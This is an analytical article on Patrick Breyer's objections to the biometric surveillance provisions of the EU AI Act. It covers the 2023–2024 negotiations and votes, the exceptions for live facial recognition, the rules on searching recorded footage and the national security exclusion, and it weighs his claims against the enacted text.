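# Patrick Breyer's criticism of the biometric surveillance rules in the EU AI Act

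## Breyer, the December 2023 deal and the votes on the AI Act

Patrick Breyer is a German jurist and digital rights activist who sat in the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party from July 2019 to July 2024. During that time the European Union negotiated its Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for others and has been in force since August 2024. Breyer voted against the Act. He objected to its rules on recognising people in public places by their faces or other bodily features. He argued that Parliament had set out to ban this kind of surveillance but ended up agreeing to rules under which governments can introduce it. Most members of his parliamentary group voted for the Act, though with some regrets about these rules.

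Before he turned to facial recognition, Breyer worked on data retention, which requires telephone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications in case the police want them. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject at Frankfurt, became a judge in the state of Schleswig-Holstein in 2004 and was a founding member of the German Pirate Party in 2006. He has also been a plaintiff in many court cases. In one, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a dynamic IP address (the changing number under which a device appears online) can be personal data. In another, begun in 2019, he tried to make the European Commission release documents about a "video lie detector" for border checks, a technology he also mentions in his complaints about the AI Act. After a term in the Schleswig-Holstein parliament, he won the German Pirates' only seat in the European Parliament. He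 joined three Czech Pirates in the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of green and regionalist parties, and sat on the civil liberties committee, one of the two committees that led Parliament's work on the Act.

### Remote biometric identification and the trilogue

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Unlocking a phone by face does not count, because the owner takes part and the phone checks for only one person. In a street, a camera films everyone who passes. Software reduces each face to a set of measurements, compares them with those of people on a watchlist, and raises an alarm if they match closely enough.

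Identification is live, or "real-time" in the Act's terms, if the comparison follows with no significant delay, so that officers can stop a person on the spot. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post", is run later on recorded footage or images, as when detectives take a face from a shop's CCTV recording and search for a match. Campaigners use a broader term, biometric mass surveillance, for scanning everyone in a public place in order to find or judge a few. Breyer uses this term constantly, but the Act does not define it, and much of his dispute with the law's supporters is about what it covers.

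An EU law of this kind needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. The Commission drafts the proposal, as it did for the AI Act in 2021, and Parliament and the Council each settle a position on it. Small teams from the two bodies then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission taking part. The result goes back to both bodies for approval, in practice as a package, because an amendment at that stage would reopen the whole deal. A member of Parliament who dislikes one chapter must therefore weigh it against all the others.

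### Parliament's position of June 2023

EU governments agreed on their position in December 2022, and Patrick Breyer, in *AI Act*, called it extremely weak on mass surveillance. In May 2023, Parliament's two lead committees instead backed a full ban on facial recognition in public spaces by 57 votes to 36 with 10 abstentions, according to a Breyer press release that circulated as Poliverso's *AI Act*. Before the full Parliament voted in June, the centre-right European People's Party tried unsuccessfully to exempt cases such as terrorist attacks and missing people from the ban on live identification, the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

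Breyer spoke in the debate the day before the vote. In the speech, printed in his *Artificial intelligence*, he called the proposed exceptions "window dressing", saying that thousands of people are sought under judges' orders at any time. He also said that biometric mass surveillance had never prevented an attack, and that up to 99 per cent of citizens had been falsely reported as suspects.

That last figure is a slip, or at any rate bad phrasing. In his written statement the next day he spoke of false alarm rates as high as 99 per cent, a different and far more plausible claim. Suppose one passer-by in 100,000 is on the watchlist and the software wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand. Among 100,000 people it will flag about 100 who are innocent and at most one who is wanted, so about 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, even though 99.9 per cent of innocent people will pass without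 triggering one. The arithmetic supports a complaint about wasted police time and wrongful stops, but not the idea that nearly the whole population would be under suspicion.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position, with the ban on live identification in public spaces intact. By 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, it rejected a cross-party motion to also ban automated behavioural surveillance. This is software that monitors how people move and act and reports whatever it classes as abnormal. Patrick Breyer acknowledged the defeat in his press release that day, *Historic vote* (2023), but still called the outcome "a historic success for the civil rights movement".

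He also warned that the police must scan everyone to look for even one person, and that governments treat exceptions of this kind as "instruction manuals" for new surveillance laws.

In the June vote, the European Parliament approved its amendments but did not pass the law. It sent the file back to committee so that negotiations with the governments could begin, according to the official minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament's position was also not quite the total ban that Breyer's headline announced. It allowed behavioural surveillance, and for recorded footage it asked for a court's authorisation. The Council wanted only to class the software used on such footage as a high-risk system, which the police may use subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight.

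### The deal and the leaked text

The talks ran through the autumn and stalled in their last month, partly over how far the police and security services should be exempt from the ban on live identification, as the American privacy organisation EPIC noted in *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023). The final round lasted 37 hours and ended late on Friday 8 December 2023. Thierry Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, took its length as proof of the vibrancy of European democracy. The Pirates later called the trilogue "intransparent".

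The European Parliament published the terms in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The negotiators had agreed to ban social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics), the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. They also agreed to ban AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as race or political belief.

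The deal kept only part of Parliament's ban on live identification. The police could use live identification with a judge's prior approval, within limits of time and place, to search for victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Parliament announced that the police would use retrospective identification, which works on recorded footage, only in the targeted search for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

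All this summarised a deal whose legal text did not yet exist. The next day, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, described the deal as a high-level compromise and warned in the headline of *EU AI Act* (2023) that it was too soon to celebrate.

No statement by Breyer from the days after the deal, 8 to 12 December, has come to light in German or English. His earliest known response dates from January 2024, when he published a leaked draft of the legal text on his website. He said the draft no longer contained the announced restriction to serious crime and would let police run facial recognition on CCTV recordings even for petty offences. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he complained that the deal now fell short of Parliament's press release. In the same statement, he placed responsibility with national governments, saying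 the law paves the way for biometric mass surveillance in countries whose governments choose it.

Like Breyer, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the Renew group, found a gap between the announcement and the text. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, she objected that the draft let the police search recordings without a court's approval and that this had not been part of the December agreement.

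It is less clear how the gap arose. Breyer wrote that the restriction "has since fallen", which suggests that the governments withdrew a concession. But *EU*, an article on the draft in the Swiss retailer Galaxus's magazine that credits Breyer's website, pointed out that the Council had already left the serious-crime limit out of its own communiqué on the deal. Parliament's negotiators may have announced more than the Council thought it had agreed to. Either way, Breyer was right that the January draft differed from what the public had been told in December.

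Fuller versions followed. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* that on 22 January the journalist Luca Bertuzzi posted an 892-page table comparing the three institutions' positions with the agreed text, and that Laura Caroli, an adviser in Parliament, shared a 258-page consolidated version. There was little time left to change the text. All 27 member states endorsed it on 2 February, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* (2024).

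### The votes of February and March 2024

On 13 February 2024 the two lead committees approved the agreement by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The same committees had voted for the full ban nine months earlier. The European Pirates immediately declared their opposition in *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024), but they also claimed to have protected fundamental rights "to a huge extent", giving as examples the ban on social scoring and the rules on e-proctoring.

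E-proctoring is the use of software to watch students during online exams. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate Party member on the internal market committee, had worked to have it classed as high-risk. He worried that such programs accuse innocent students, especially those with disabilities or dark skin, and that a badly trained one might mistake noise in a dormitory corridor for cheating. Under the Act, suppliers and users of the software must meet stricter requirements.

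Kolaja and Breyer rejected the deal for somewhat different reasons. In the statement that the European Pirates (2024) issued on the day of the final vote, Kolaja said that AI clearly needed rules and the Act had merits, but that in the end "the negatives outweigh the positives". Breyer said that, however important it was to regulate AI, defending democracy against becoming a high-tech surveillance state was "not negotiable". He said that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance but was now legitimising it, and that the Act gave governments, including Hungary's, an instruction manual for introducing it. He had used the same phrase in June 2023 about the exceptions that governments were then demanding.

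He backed this with a list of technologies that would not be banned: behavioural monitoring, live facial surveillance, searches of recordings for petty offences, racial classification and the video lie detector. Parliament itself had voted down a ban on behavioural monitoring in June, before the trilogue dealt with the matter, which conflicts with the Pirates' account that national governments spoiled a good parliamentary text behind closed doors. Parliament's summary of the December deal listed race among the traits by which biometric systems may not sort people, so Breyer's charge about racial classification depends on exceptions in the detailed wording. The Pirates' account is accurate on live identification, because Parliament entered the talks seeking a ban and ended up accepting exceptions.

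The plenary adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Pirates' statement had announced how they would vote, and the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) confirms it. It lists Breyer among the 46 who voted against, along with Kolaja and the two other Czech Pirates, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa. Hahn abstained.

HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the Pirates were isolated among their allies. Of the 64 Greens/EFA members who took part, 58 voted in favour and six, including four Pirates, voted against. The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against, more than any other group.

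The freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 made a complaint similar to Breyer's, but in a milder tone, in *EU* (2024). It welcomed the bans on social scoring and predictive policing but objected that the ban on identifying people in public covered only live systems and had wide exceptions even for those.

The Greens/EFA group (2024) called the Act a "historic step". Sergey Lagodinsky, who had followed the legislation for the group in the civil liberties committee, conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but said that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. He listed three gains: the ban on monitoring the emotions of students and employees, the limits on predictive policing, and the duty on some users of AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

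Lagodinsky compared the law with what the Commission had proposed in 2021, while Breyer compared it with what Parliament had voted for in June 2023. The law could be stricter than the Commission's proposal and still laxer than Parliament's text. A defeat in plenary would at best have reopened talks with the same governments, less than three months before the European elections. It would not have restored the June text. With 523 votes in favour, the Pirates could vote on principle without putting the ban on social scoring at risk.

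## Live facial recognition to find suspects and prevent threats

The Act in principle forbids police from using live identification. In January 2024, however, Breyer wrote that the law would allow governments to put any public space in Europe under permanent facial surveillance. Whether he was right depends on the exceptions to the ban, the conditions for using them, and how judges apply those conditions.

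### The ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h), in the final text that the Council of the EU published, prohibits live identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement purposes, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

1. the targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and the search for missing persons;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat and either present or foreseeable;
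3. the search for a person suspected of an offence in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in the country concerned is at least four years.

The European Commission's *Annex II* page lists sixteen groups of offences. They include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, as well as drug trafficking, environmental crime, sabotage and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences. The list does not include ordinary theft, burglary or fraud. The four-year test is based on the maximum sentence under national law, not the sentence a particular suspect is likely to receive.

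None of this gives the police a power to scan anyone. A member state must first pass a law of its own, in which it may open all three exceptions, some of them or none, and it must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days. Where there is no such law the ban is complete, and has been since 2 February 2025. (Denmark is outside these rules, and Ireland partly so, because of their opt-outs from EU police and justice law.)

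In a country with such a law, the police must assess how a system will affect fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before they first use it. Each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The court or authority may approve a use only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the period, area and range of people to what is strictly necessary. Under Article 5(2), the police may use the system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual".

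In an emergency, the police may start scanning without authorisation, provided they request it within 24 hours. According to the February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the 24 hours generally start when the system makes its first comparison. If authorisation is refused, the police must stop at once and delete what they have collected, including any watchlist they built for the search. The Act sets no deadline for the decision, so unless national law does, scanning can continue for more than a day before anyone outside the police has approved it.

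### Over 6,000 wanted people

Breyer argued that the Act's permission to use facial recognition to find wanted people never runs out and covers every public place. Over 6,000 people, he said, are wanted on European arrest warrants for the offences that the Act lists. Such a warrant is a judicial decision by which one member state asks another to arrest and hand over a suspect or a convicted person. He repeated the argument in the European Pirates' statement after the committee vote of February 2024. Breyer stated only the number and the conclusion, but the argument also relies on searching for these people being a permitted objective, on there always being somebody to search for, and on the police not knowing where they are, so that any of them could be in any public place.

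Breyer gave no source for the number, and none has been found. The version of his statement in the online outlet EU Reporter has two footnotes, one to Parliament's press release on the December 2023 deal and one to the leaked draft, but neither supports the number. In earlier versions of the argument, he spoke only of the "thousands" of victims, threats and suspects who are wanted at any time. He said this when a draft by the Council presidency leaked, and he used almost the same words about the governments' position of December 2022.

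The closest official statistics are on European arrest warrants. Member states issued 14,789 of these in 2021 and surrendered 5,144 people, according to Agence Europe's *Member States' judicial authorities issued 14,789 European arrest warrants in 2021*. Breyer could have used the underlying report, the European Commission's *Statistics on the practical operation of the European arrest warrant* (2023), which came out six months before his statement. But the number of warrants issued in a year is not the number of people still at large, because some warrants stay open for years and one person may be the subject of several. Many warrants also concern offences outside Annex II. Theft and criminal damage were the largest category in 2021, with 2,162 warrants, and fraud and corruption accounted for another 1,278.

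The number of people who meet the Act's conditions may be well above 6,000. The European Commission points out that police can use the third exception without a European arrest warrant, so suspects sought only within one country also count. The argument would still work with 600 people, as long as somebody is always wanted. But it also assumes that being wanted is reason enough to look for a person anywhere, which Article 5(2) puts in doubt.

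### A watchlist at a railway station

Suppose the police in a country that allows all three exceptions ask a judge for permission to run a station's cameras for a year against a watchlist of 6,000 people wanted for Annex II offences. About 100,000 people pass through the station each day. The police know nothing about the movements of anyone on the list, but they can support their request with a statistic. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so about one in 75,000 is on the list. If wanted people travelled as much as everyone else, slightly more than one of them would pass the cameras on an average day.

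The judge ought to refuse, because an average does not indicate that a particular person will be there, and 6,000 people are not a "specifically targeted individual". The European Commission discusses two very similar cases. In the first, the police scan faces at the entrances to a city festival and compare them with a watchlist of people with outstanding arrest warrants for drug trafficking and sexual offences. The Commission considers this unlawful, because the police may not use the technology broadly in the hope of finding wanted criminals. In the second, a police van outside a football stadium looks for a mixed list of suspects, people of interest to the intelligence services and vulnerable people with mental health problems. The Commission concedes that the police could lawfully search for some of them, but finds the list too unspecific and unconnected with the match. It also rules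 out face recognition in the street for general security or crime prevention, because this would mean monitoring everyone indefinitely.

On this reading, the middle step of Breyer's argument fails, because the police are not entitled to search everywhere a person might conceivably be just because that person is wanted.

The outcome changes if the police have a photograph of one drug trafficker and a tip that he will arrive by train this weekend. The Commission accepts a search of this kind in its festival example, where the police have reason to believe that a particular wanted man will attend. Yet the software still has to measure every traveller's face to find his. Breyer said in June 2023 that the police must scan everyone to look for even one person, and this is true of lawful searches too. Article 5(2) restricts when, where and for whom the police may search, but it cannot prevent bystanders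 from being scanned during those searches.

A judge has a good deal of room to be lenient in cases that fall between these two requests. Article 5 sets no maximum duration, no maximum number of names and no minimum interval between authorisations. The Commission accepts that the police may extend a search if necessary, and that they may install cameras capable of face recognition at a city's main station and leave them there, so long as they get permission each time they switch the function on. A lenient judge could treat a suspect's relatives in the city, or an old train ticket, as a clear indication.

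If each authorisation covered one suspect for one week, 52 suspects, fewer than one in a hundred of Breyer's 6,000, would be enough to keep the station's cameras running all year, even though each authorisation would look narrow on its own. To do the same at 100 stations, the police would need 5,200 authorisations a year, each with some evidence that the suspect would turn up at that station. Under weak supervision, the Act could thus allow permanent scanning at a few busy places, but it is much harder to see how it could do so in "any public space".

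The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, which it may amend or withdraw. They have some influence. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases *Prohibited practices*, its overview of the bans, on them. But they do not bind national judges, and the meaning of "specifically targeted" is for the European Court of Justice to decide.

### A foreseeable terrorist attack

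The second exception is harder to limit because it concerns a threat rather than a named suspect. When Parliament announced the December 2023 deal, it mentioned a "specific and present" terrorist threat. The enacted text also covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat, and an attack on a large European station is always foreseeable in the everyday sense of the word.

The European Commission reads "foreseeable" more narrowly. It takes its standard from the European Court of Justice's rulings on data retention, under which a threat is foreseeable only when "sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen". A government cannot meet this test just by raising its national alert level, because "foreseeable" has its own meaning in EU law. The threat must also be of an attack, rather than a general danger of terrorism. If the police at the station could point only to a high alert level, the judge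 would have to refuse their request.

An intelligence service might report that a known group is planning to attack trains in the region, but not know which members will do it or where. The Commission would then let the police search without naming a suspect, provided they have a database of the group members' biometric data. It also foresees searches for several "terrorists on the move" whose target is unclear. Such a search could cover several stations and last for weeks, and the police could ask for more time as long as the warning remained valid.

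Judges have less control over live facial recognition when police use it to prevent a threat than when they use it to find a suspected trafficker. The evidence may come from informants or foreign services whom the judge cannot question, and few judges would want to risk switching off the cameras before an attack. A threat may also last for years, whereas a search for one suspect ends with an arrest. Breyer based his warning about permanent surveillance on arrest warrants, but the warning is stronger for threats, although police still need concrete information and not just a general fear.

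### The case for the exceptions

The lawmakers explained the exceptions in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describing them as "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined" and saying that the public interest in them must outweigh the risks. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had earlier defended face recognition in a reply to critics, citing missing children and criminal suspects. Patrick Breyer published her reply and disputed it.

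The European Commission's examples of live facial recognition include a search for a kidnapped child whom the kidnapper is believed to be moving by car, which the police may carry out within a set area and period. In another example, after an attack on a Christmas market, the police use cameras at the nearby station, and at the stations where departing trains will stop, to see where the attacker is going. Speed matters in both cases, and searching recordings the next day would be of little help. Breyer is right that the police would have to scan thousands of innocent people in both cases, but many people would accept an hour of scanning to find a kidnapped child. The total ban Parliament wanted in June 2023 would have prohibited such a search.

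The exceptions also became narrower during the negotiations. The German legal newsletter FIREU described an earlier draft that covered suspects in any of the 32 offences on the European arrest warrant's list, if the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final text lists 16 offences and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years. The day after the deal, EDRi acknowledged that the conditions were narrower than governments had wanted, but warned that they still opened a path to mass surveillance.

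The Commission holds that the body authorising a search must be independent of the investigation. It relies on a European Court of Justice ruling about public prosecutors, and applies the same reasoning to investigating judges who supervise the police. This is a serious safeguard where courts are independent, but a weaker one where the government influences them. Breyer had such governments in mind when he named Hungary.

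Outsiders will find it hard to check how strict the judges are. The police register their systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. They must report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but may leave out sensitive operational details. The Commission publishes yearly reports based on aggregated figures. National authorities must tell the Commission how many requests the judges decided and with what result, so it should at least notice if a country's judges never refuse.

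### False alarms

Breyer also called facial recognition "error-prone". In his answer to von der Leyen, he argued that with false positives of up to 99 per cent, the technology could not be called a "targeted search". As in June 2023, the figure is plausible only as the share of alarms that are false, and it depends heavily on how often the software mistakes an innocent person for someone on the list. The table assumes that one wanted person passes through the station each day among 100,000 others, and that the software recognises that person.

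| Innocent passers-by wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every ten days | 9% |

The rates in the first column are assumptions chosen to show the range. Breyer's number fits the first row, but he cited no test in his January 2024 statement to show that police systems perform at that rate. With software a thousand times better, most alarms would be correct. The police can also lower the rate by requiring a closer match before the system raises an alarm, but they then miss more of the people they are looking for, even as they stop fewer innocent people.

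Article 5 sets no maximum error rate. The European Commission suggests that national laws might specify minimum accuracy and matching thresholds, and asks the police to describe the system's performance in their impact assessment. An average error rate can hide higher rates for some groups, and the Act's recitals warn of biased results with regard to age, ethnicity, race, sex and disability.

The software compares each passing face with every face on the watchlist, so the chance of a false match grows roughly in proportion to the number of names. If a list of 6,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, the same software with a single name would produce about one in 60 days. If the tip about the drug trafficker gives the police an even chance of seeing him during the weekend, only about one alarm in sixteen would be false, even though the same software was wrong 99 times out of 100 when it searched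 for everyone on the list. The complaint about errors is therefore much weaker against a search for one man on good information than against the year-long search for 6,000 people, which Article 5(2) should prevent anyway.

Some false alarms will remain. The Act forbids any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, and Article 14 requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before the police act on it. National law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate. Checking matches takes the most staff when the watchlist is long and alarms are frequent, so the police will have most reason to ask for a waiver in the searches where innocent people most need the second check.

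## Recorded footage, national security and other permitted uses

To use live identification, police need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority, and must pursue one of three listed objectives. If they are looking for a suspect, the crime must also be on the Act's list. They can run the same software on recorded footage under much looser conditions. This was Breyer's first complaint about the leaked text in January 2024, and the rule's history supports much of it.

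### Three versions of the rule

In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament (2023) put retrospective identification on its list of banned practices, with one exception. The police could analyse footage of public places if a judge had approved it beforehand and it was strictly necessary for a targeted search connected with a specific serious crime that had already taken place. "Serious" meant the crimes in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, such as terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking and organised crime. The rule was so strict that detectives could not have used face recognition on footage of an ordinary killing, because murder is not on the treaty's list.

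The governments opposed both the ban and the requirement for a judge's approval. The German journalist Maximilian Henning published the Council's demands for the final trilogue in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. Under these, the police would only have had to notify two supervisory authorities that they were using such a system, and each country could have passed stricter rules. The deal announced in December 2023 was between the two positions, and the enacted text was closer to the Council's than the deal had been.

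| | Parliament, June 2023 | Announcement, December 2023 | Article 26(10), as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | Cross-border crimes listed in the EU treaty | "A serious crime", not defined | Any criminal offence |
| Approval | By a judge, always beforehand | By a judge, beforehand | By a court or other authority, up to 48 hours later; none for the first identification of a suspect |
| Legal form | Ban with one exception | Limited to targeted searches | Permitted high-risk system with duties for the police |

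According to Biometric Update, which relied on Politico, the looser wording was already in the full text that the Council had drafted by 22 December, two weeks after the deal. A coalition of campaign groups says in Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that Spain, which led the talks for the governments, had promised that nothing of substance would change after 8 December, and that governments then pressed Parliament into giving up the limit. If the coalition is right, Breyer was correct that the restriction "has since fallen", and Parliament had not simply misreported the deal.

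Svenja Hahn, the liberal negotiator, reacted very differently to the two texts. "We succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance," she said on 9 December, in a collection of responses published by Reuters (2023). She admitted that resistance from the member states had made a complete ban on live identification impossible, and that only Germany had wanted one. In January she called the text an "attack on civil rights" and said it could allow the technology to be used in ways otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China.

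Hahn's reversal is less abrupt than it looks, because in December she was judging announced terms that required a judge's involvement and a serious crime. It is also stronger evidence of a change than Breyer's protest, because he had opposed exceptions from the start, while she had helped negotiate the deal and praised it in public, and had good reason to keep defending it.

### From a face to a name

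The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the enacted rule in full. Suppose, for example, that a camera at a railway depot films a man spraying paint on a train, and the police do not know who he is.

The police need a link to a criminal offence. Damaging property is generally a crime, and Article 26(10) sets no minimum sentence, so the graffiti is enough. The police compare the man's face with their photographs of known offenders and obtain a name. They need no authorisation for this, because the Act exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" as long as it is based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Footage of the man holding the spray can would qualify. A Bundestag paper critical of the Act notes that the police do not need approval for this step even afterwards.

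Suppose police have a suspect for graffiti on a train and want to know which other trains he has painted. To look for his face in recordings from other stations, they must apply to a court, or to an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They must do so before the search or without undue delay, and within 48 hours at the latest. Unlike with live identification, they can apply afterwards without showing that the case was urgent. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. But software can search a recording quickly, so the officers may well have seen the result by then.

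The exemption thus covers the most obvious use of the technology, identifying an unknown face, and a court reviews only the searches that follow. There is a case for this division, because comparing one face from a crime scene with police photographs reveals little about anyone else, while tracing a known person through a city's recordings can show whom they meet and where they worship. But it also means that in many minor cases no judge will ever consider whether face recognition was proportionate.

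Other duties apply even when the police need no authorisation. Each use must be strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, and officers must document it in the police file, which the supervisory authorities can ask to see. The police must also send those authorities annual reports, but may leave out sensitive operational details. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. Under a clause that the Council had wanted, member states may pass stricter laws, including ones that restore the limit to serious crime.

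Article 26(10) also prohibits the police from using such systems "in an untargeted way, without any link to" an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a missing person. The wording is ambiguous. If "without any link to" merely explains "untargeted", any search connected with an offence counts as targeted, however many people it covers. Reclaim Your Face warned that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime might be enough. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95* supports a stricter reading, under which the police must limit each search to particular individuals, places and times and to a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. Searching every face in a month of station recordings to see who had been near a theft would count as targeted under the first reading but not under the stricter one. Recitals guide the courts but do not bind them as articles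 do.

The Act does not specify how old a recording must be for a search of it to count as retrospective. According to Galaxus, Hahn also feared that a few minutes might be enough, so the police could avoid the stricter rules on live identification by waiting briefly. The privacy think tank FPF notes that a minor artificial delay does not take a system out of the live category, and that the question depends on the facts of each case. This addresses deliberate evasion, but the police and the courts still have no fixed threshold.

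For now, the police do not have to follow Article 26(10). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. If Parliament's version had remained among the bans in Article 5, it would have applied since February 2025. Until the duties apply, only national law and data protection law restrict searches of recordings.

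### Sprayers, Como and Hamburg

Breyer gave three examples of what the draft would permit. Cities could drive out homeless people for "trespassing", "as happened in Como, Italy". They could prosecute graffiti sprayers for damaging property. The police could use facial recognition on demonstrators, as they had after the G20 summit in Hamburg.

Breyer was right about graffiti sprayers. A court might find face recognition disproportionate for graffiti, but the police do not need to ask a court if they only want to identify the sprayer.

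Como is a weaker example. The city installed cameras with face recognition in a park near its main railway station, where migrants had camped in 2016. Italy's data protection authority found in 2020 that the city had no legal basis for the system, and the city suspended it. Breyer gave no source for his claim about evictions. The cameras were also meant to watch the park live, and the Act now forbids live identification for law enforcement in a case like this, because trespassing is not an Annex II offence. His warning therefore applies only to recordings in places where trespassing is a crime. Hahn said that the police could use face recognition even for minor administrative offences, which goes further than the enacted text, since Article 26(10) refers to criminal offences.

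Hamburg police searched recordings on a large scale after the riots at the July 2017 G20 summit. They gathered photographs and video from their own cameras, public transport, the media and private individuals, and used software to build a searchable database of the faces. The city's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete the database in 2018, objecting that they had measured the faces of many people who were not suspected of anything. A court overturned the order in 2019, and the police deleted the database in 2020, when they no longer needed it.

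Breyer said only that the Act did not exclude such a search, which is correct. The Hamburg police were investigating actual offences and had a closed set of footage, so they could probably have satisfied even the stricter reading of Article 26(10). Under the December announcement, they could have searched for people suspected of the worst violence, such as arson, but perhaps not for someone who had thrown a bottle. Parliament's June text would have ruled out nearly all of the search, because rioting and arson are not on the treaty's list.

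Galaxus also reported another effect of the change, raised by Ella Jakubowska of EDRi. Once any offence is enough, what the police may use face recognition for depends on each country's criminal code, and she gave abortion in Poland as an example. A government can search recordings for more kinds of people by creating a new crime, without amending the AI Act. A fixed European list of offences would have prevented this.

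### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves national security to the member states, whichever body they entrust with it. It also exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company sells or uses them.

Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of each use. Suppose the police run face recognition at a station to find a kidnapped child, and the domestic intelligence service uses the same cameras to follow suspected foreign agents. The Act binds the police but not the intelligence service. Under the recital reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, even a system sold for police work falls outside the Act when someone uses it for national security. The service then does not have to get authorisation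 under Article 5, register the system or send reports, although national law may impose similar duties.

Breyer did not mention this exclusion in his statements of January, February and March 2024, nor in an interview before the June elections. Other critics made the detailed case against it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) that governments could use the vague notion of national security to get round the Act's safeguards, and that a blanket exemption went beyond the EU treaties. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, objected that states could exempt any activity they considered relevant to national security.

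France's representative told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to Council minutes obtained by Investigate Europe. Eight other countries later supported the French position. The text the Council presented in the final trilogue, published by Henning, was nevertheless narrower than the one enacted. It excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, and protected national security only through a general clause on member states' powers. The enacted version names national security in both the exclusion and the general clause.

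Defenders of the national security exemption reply that the EU has no power to regulate this field. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Act relies on that article to explain the exemption in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). On this view, Parliament could not have won the point in negotiations.

The reply justifies an exclusion, but perhaps not one this wide. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the European Court of Justice interprets such exclusions strictly. In a 2020 ruling on data retention, the Court held that only purely governmental activities escape EU law, so the law still applies when a state makes a telephone company store data for its spies. Article 2(3) does not make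 this distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore conflicts with case law that ranks above the Act. Regardless, EU data protection law would still apply when the faces come from a private company's cameras.

The Act does not appoint anyone to decide in advance whether a use qualifies, so in practice the government decides first, by treating the use as exempt. The Commission and the national authorities can challenge that decision, and the Court makes the final ruling if a case reaches it. The Court defines national security fairly narrowly. It covers dangers, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its people, and the Court distinguishes these from the general risk of disturbances and serious crimes. Investigate Europe warned that police with national security concerns could now freely watch climate protests. An ordinary protest would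 not meet the Court's standard, but the people filmed may never learn of the surveillance and so may be unable to challenge it.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that the exceptions would make little difference, because a practice the Act exempts is not automatically legal and national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that oversight mostly begins after a violation. Her objection is particularly strong for secret surveillance, and the protection Ekker describes depends on each country's constitution and courts.

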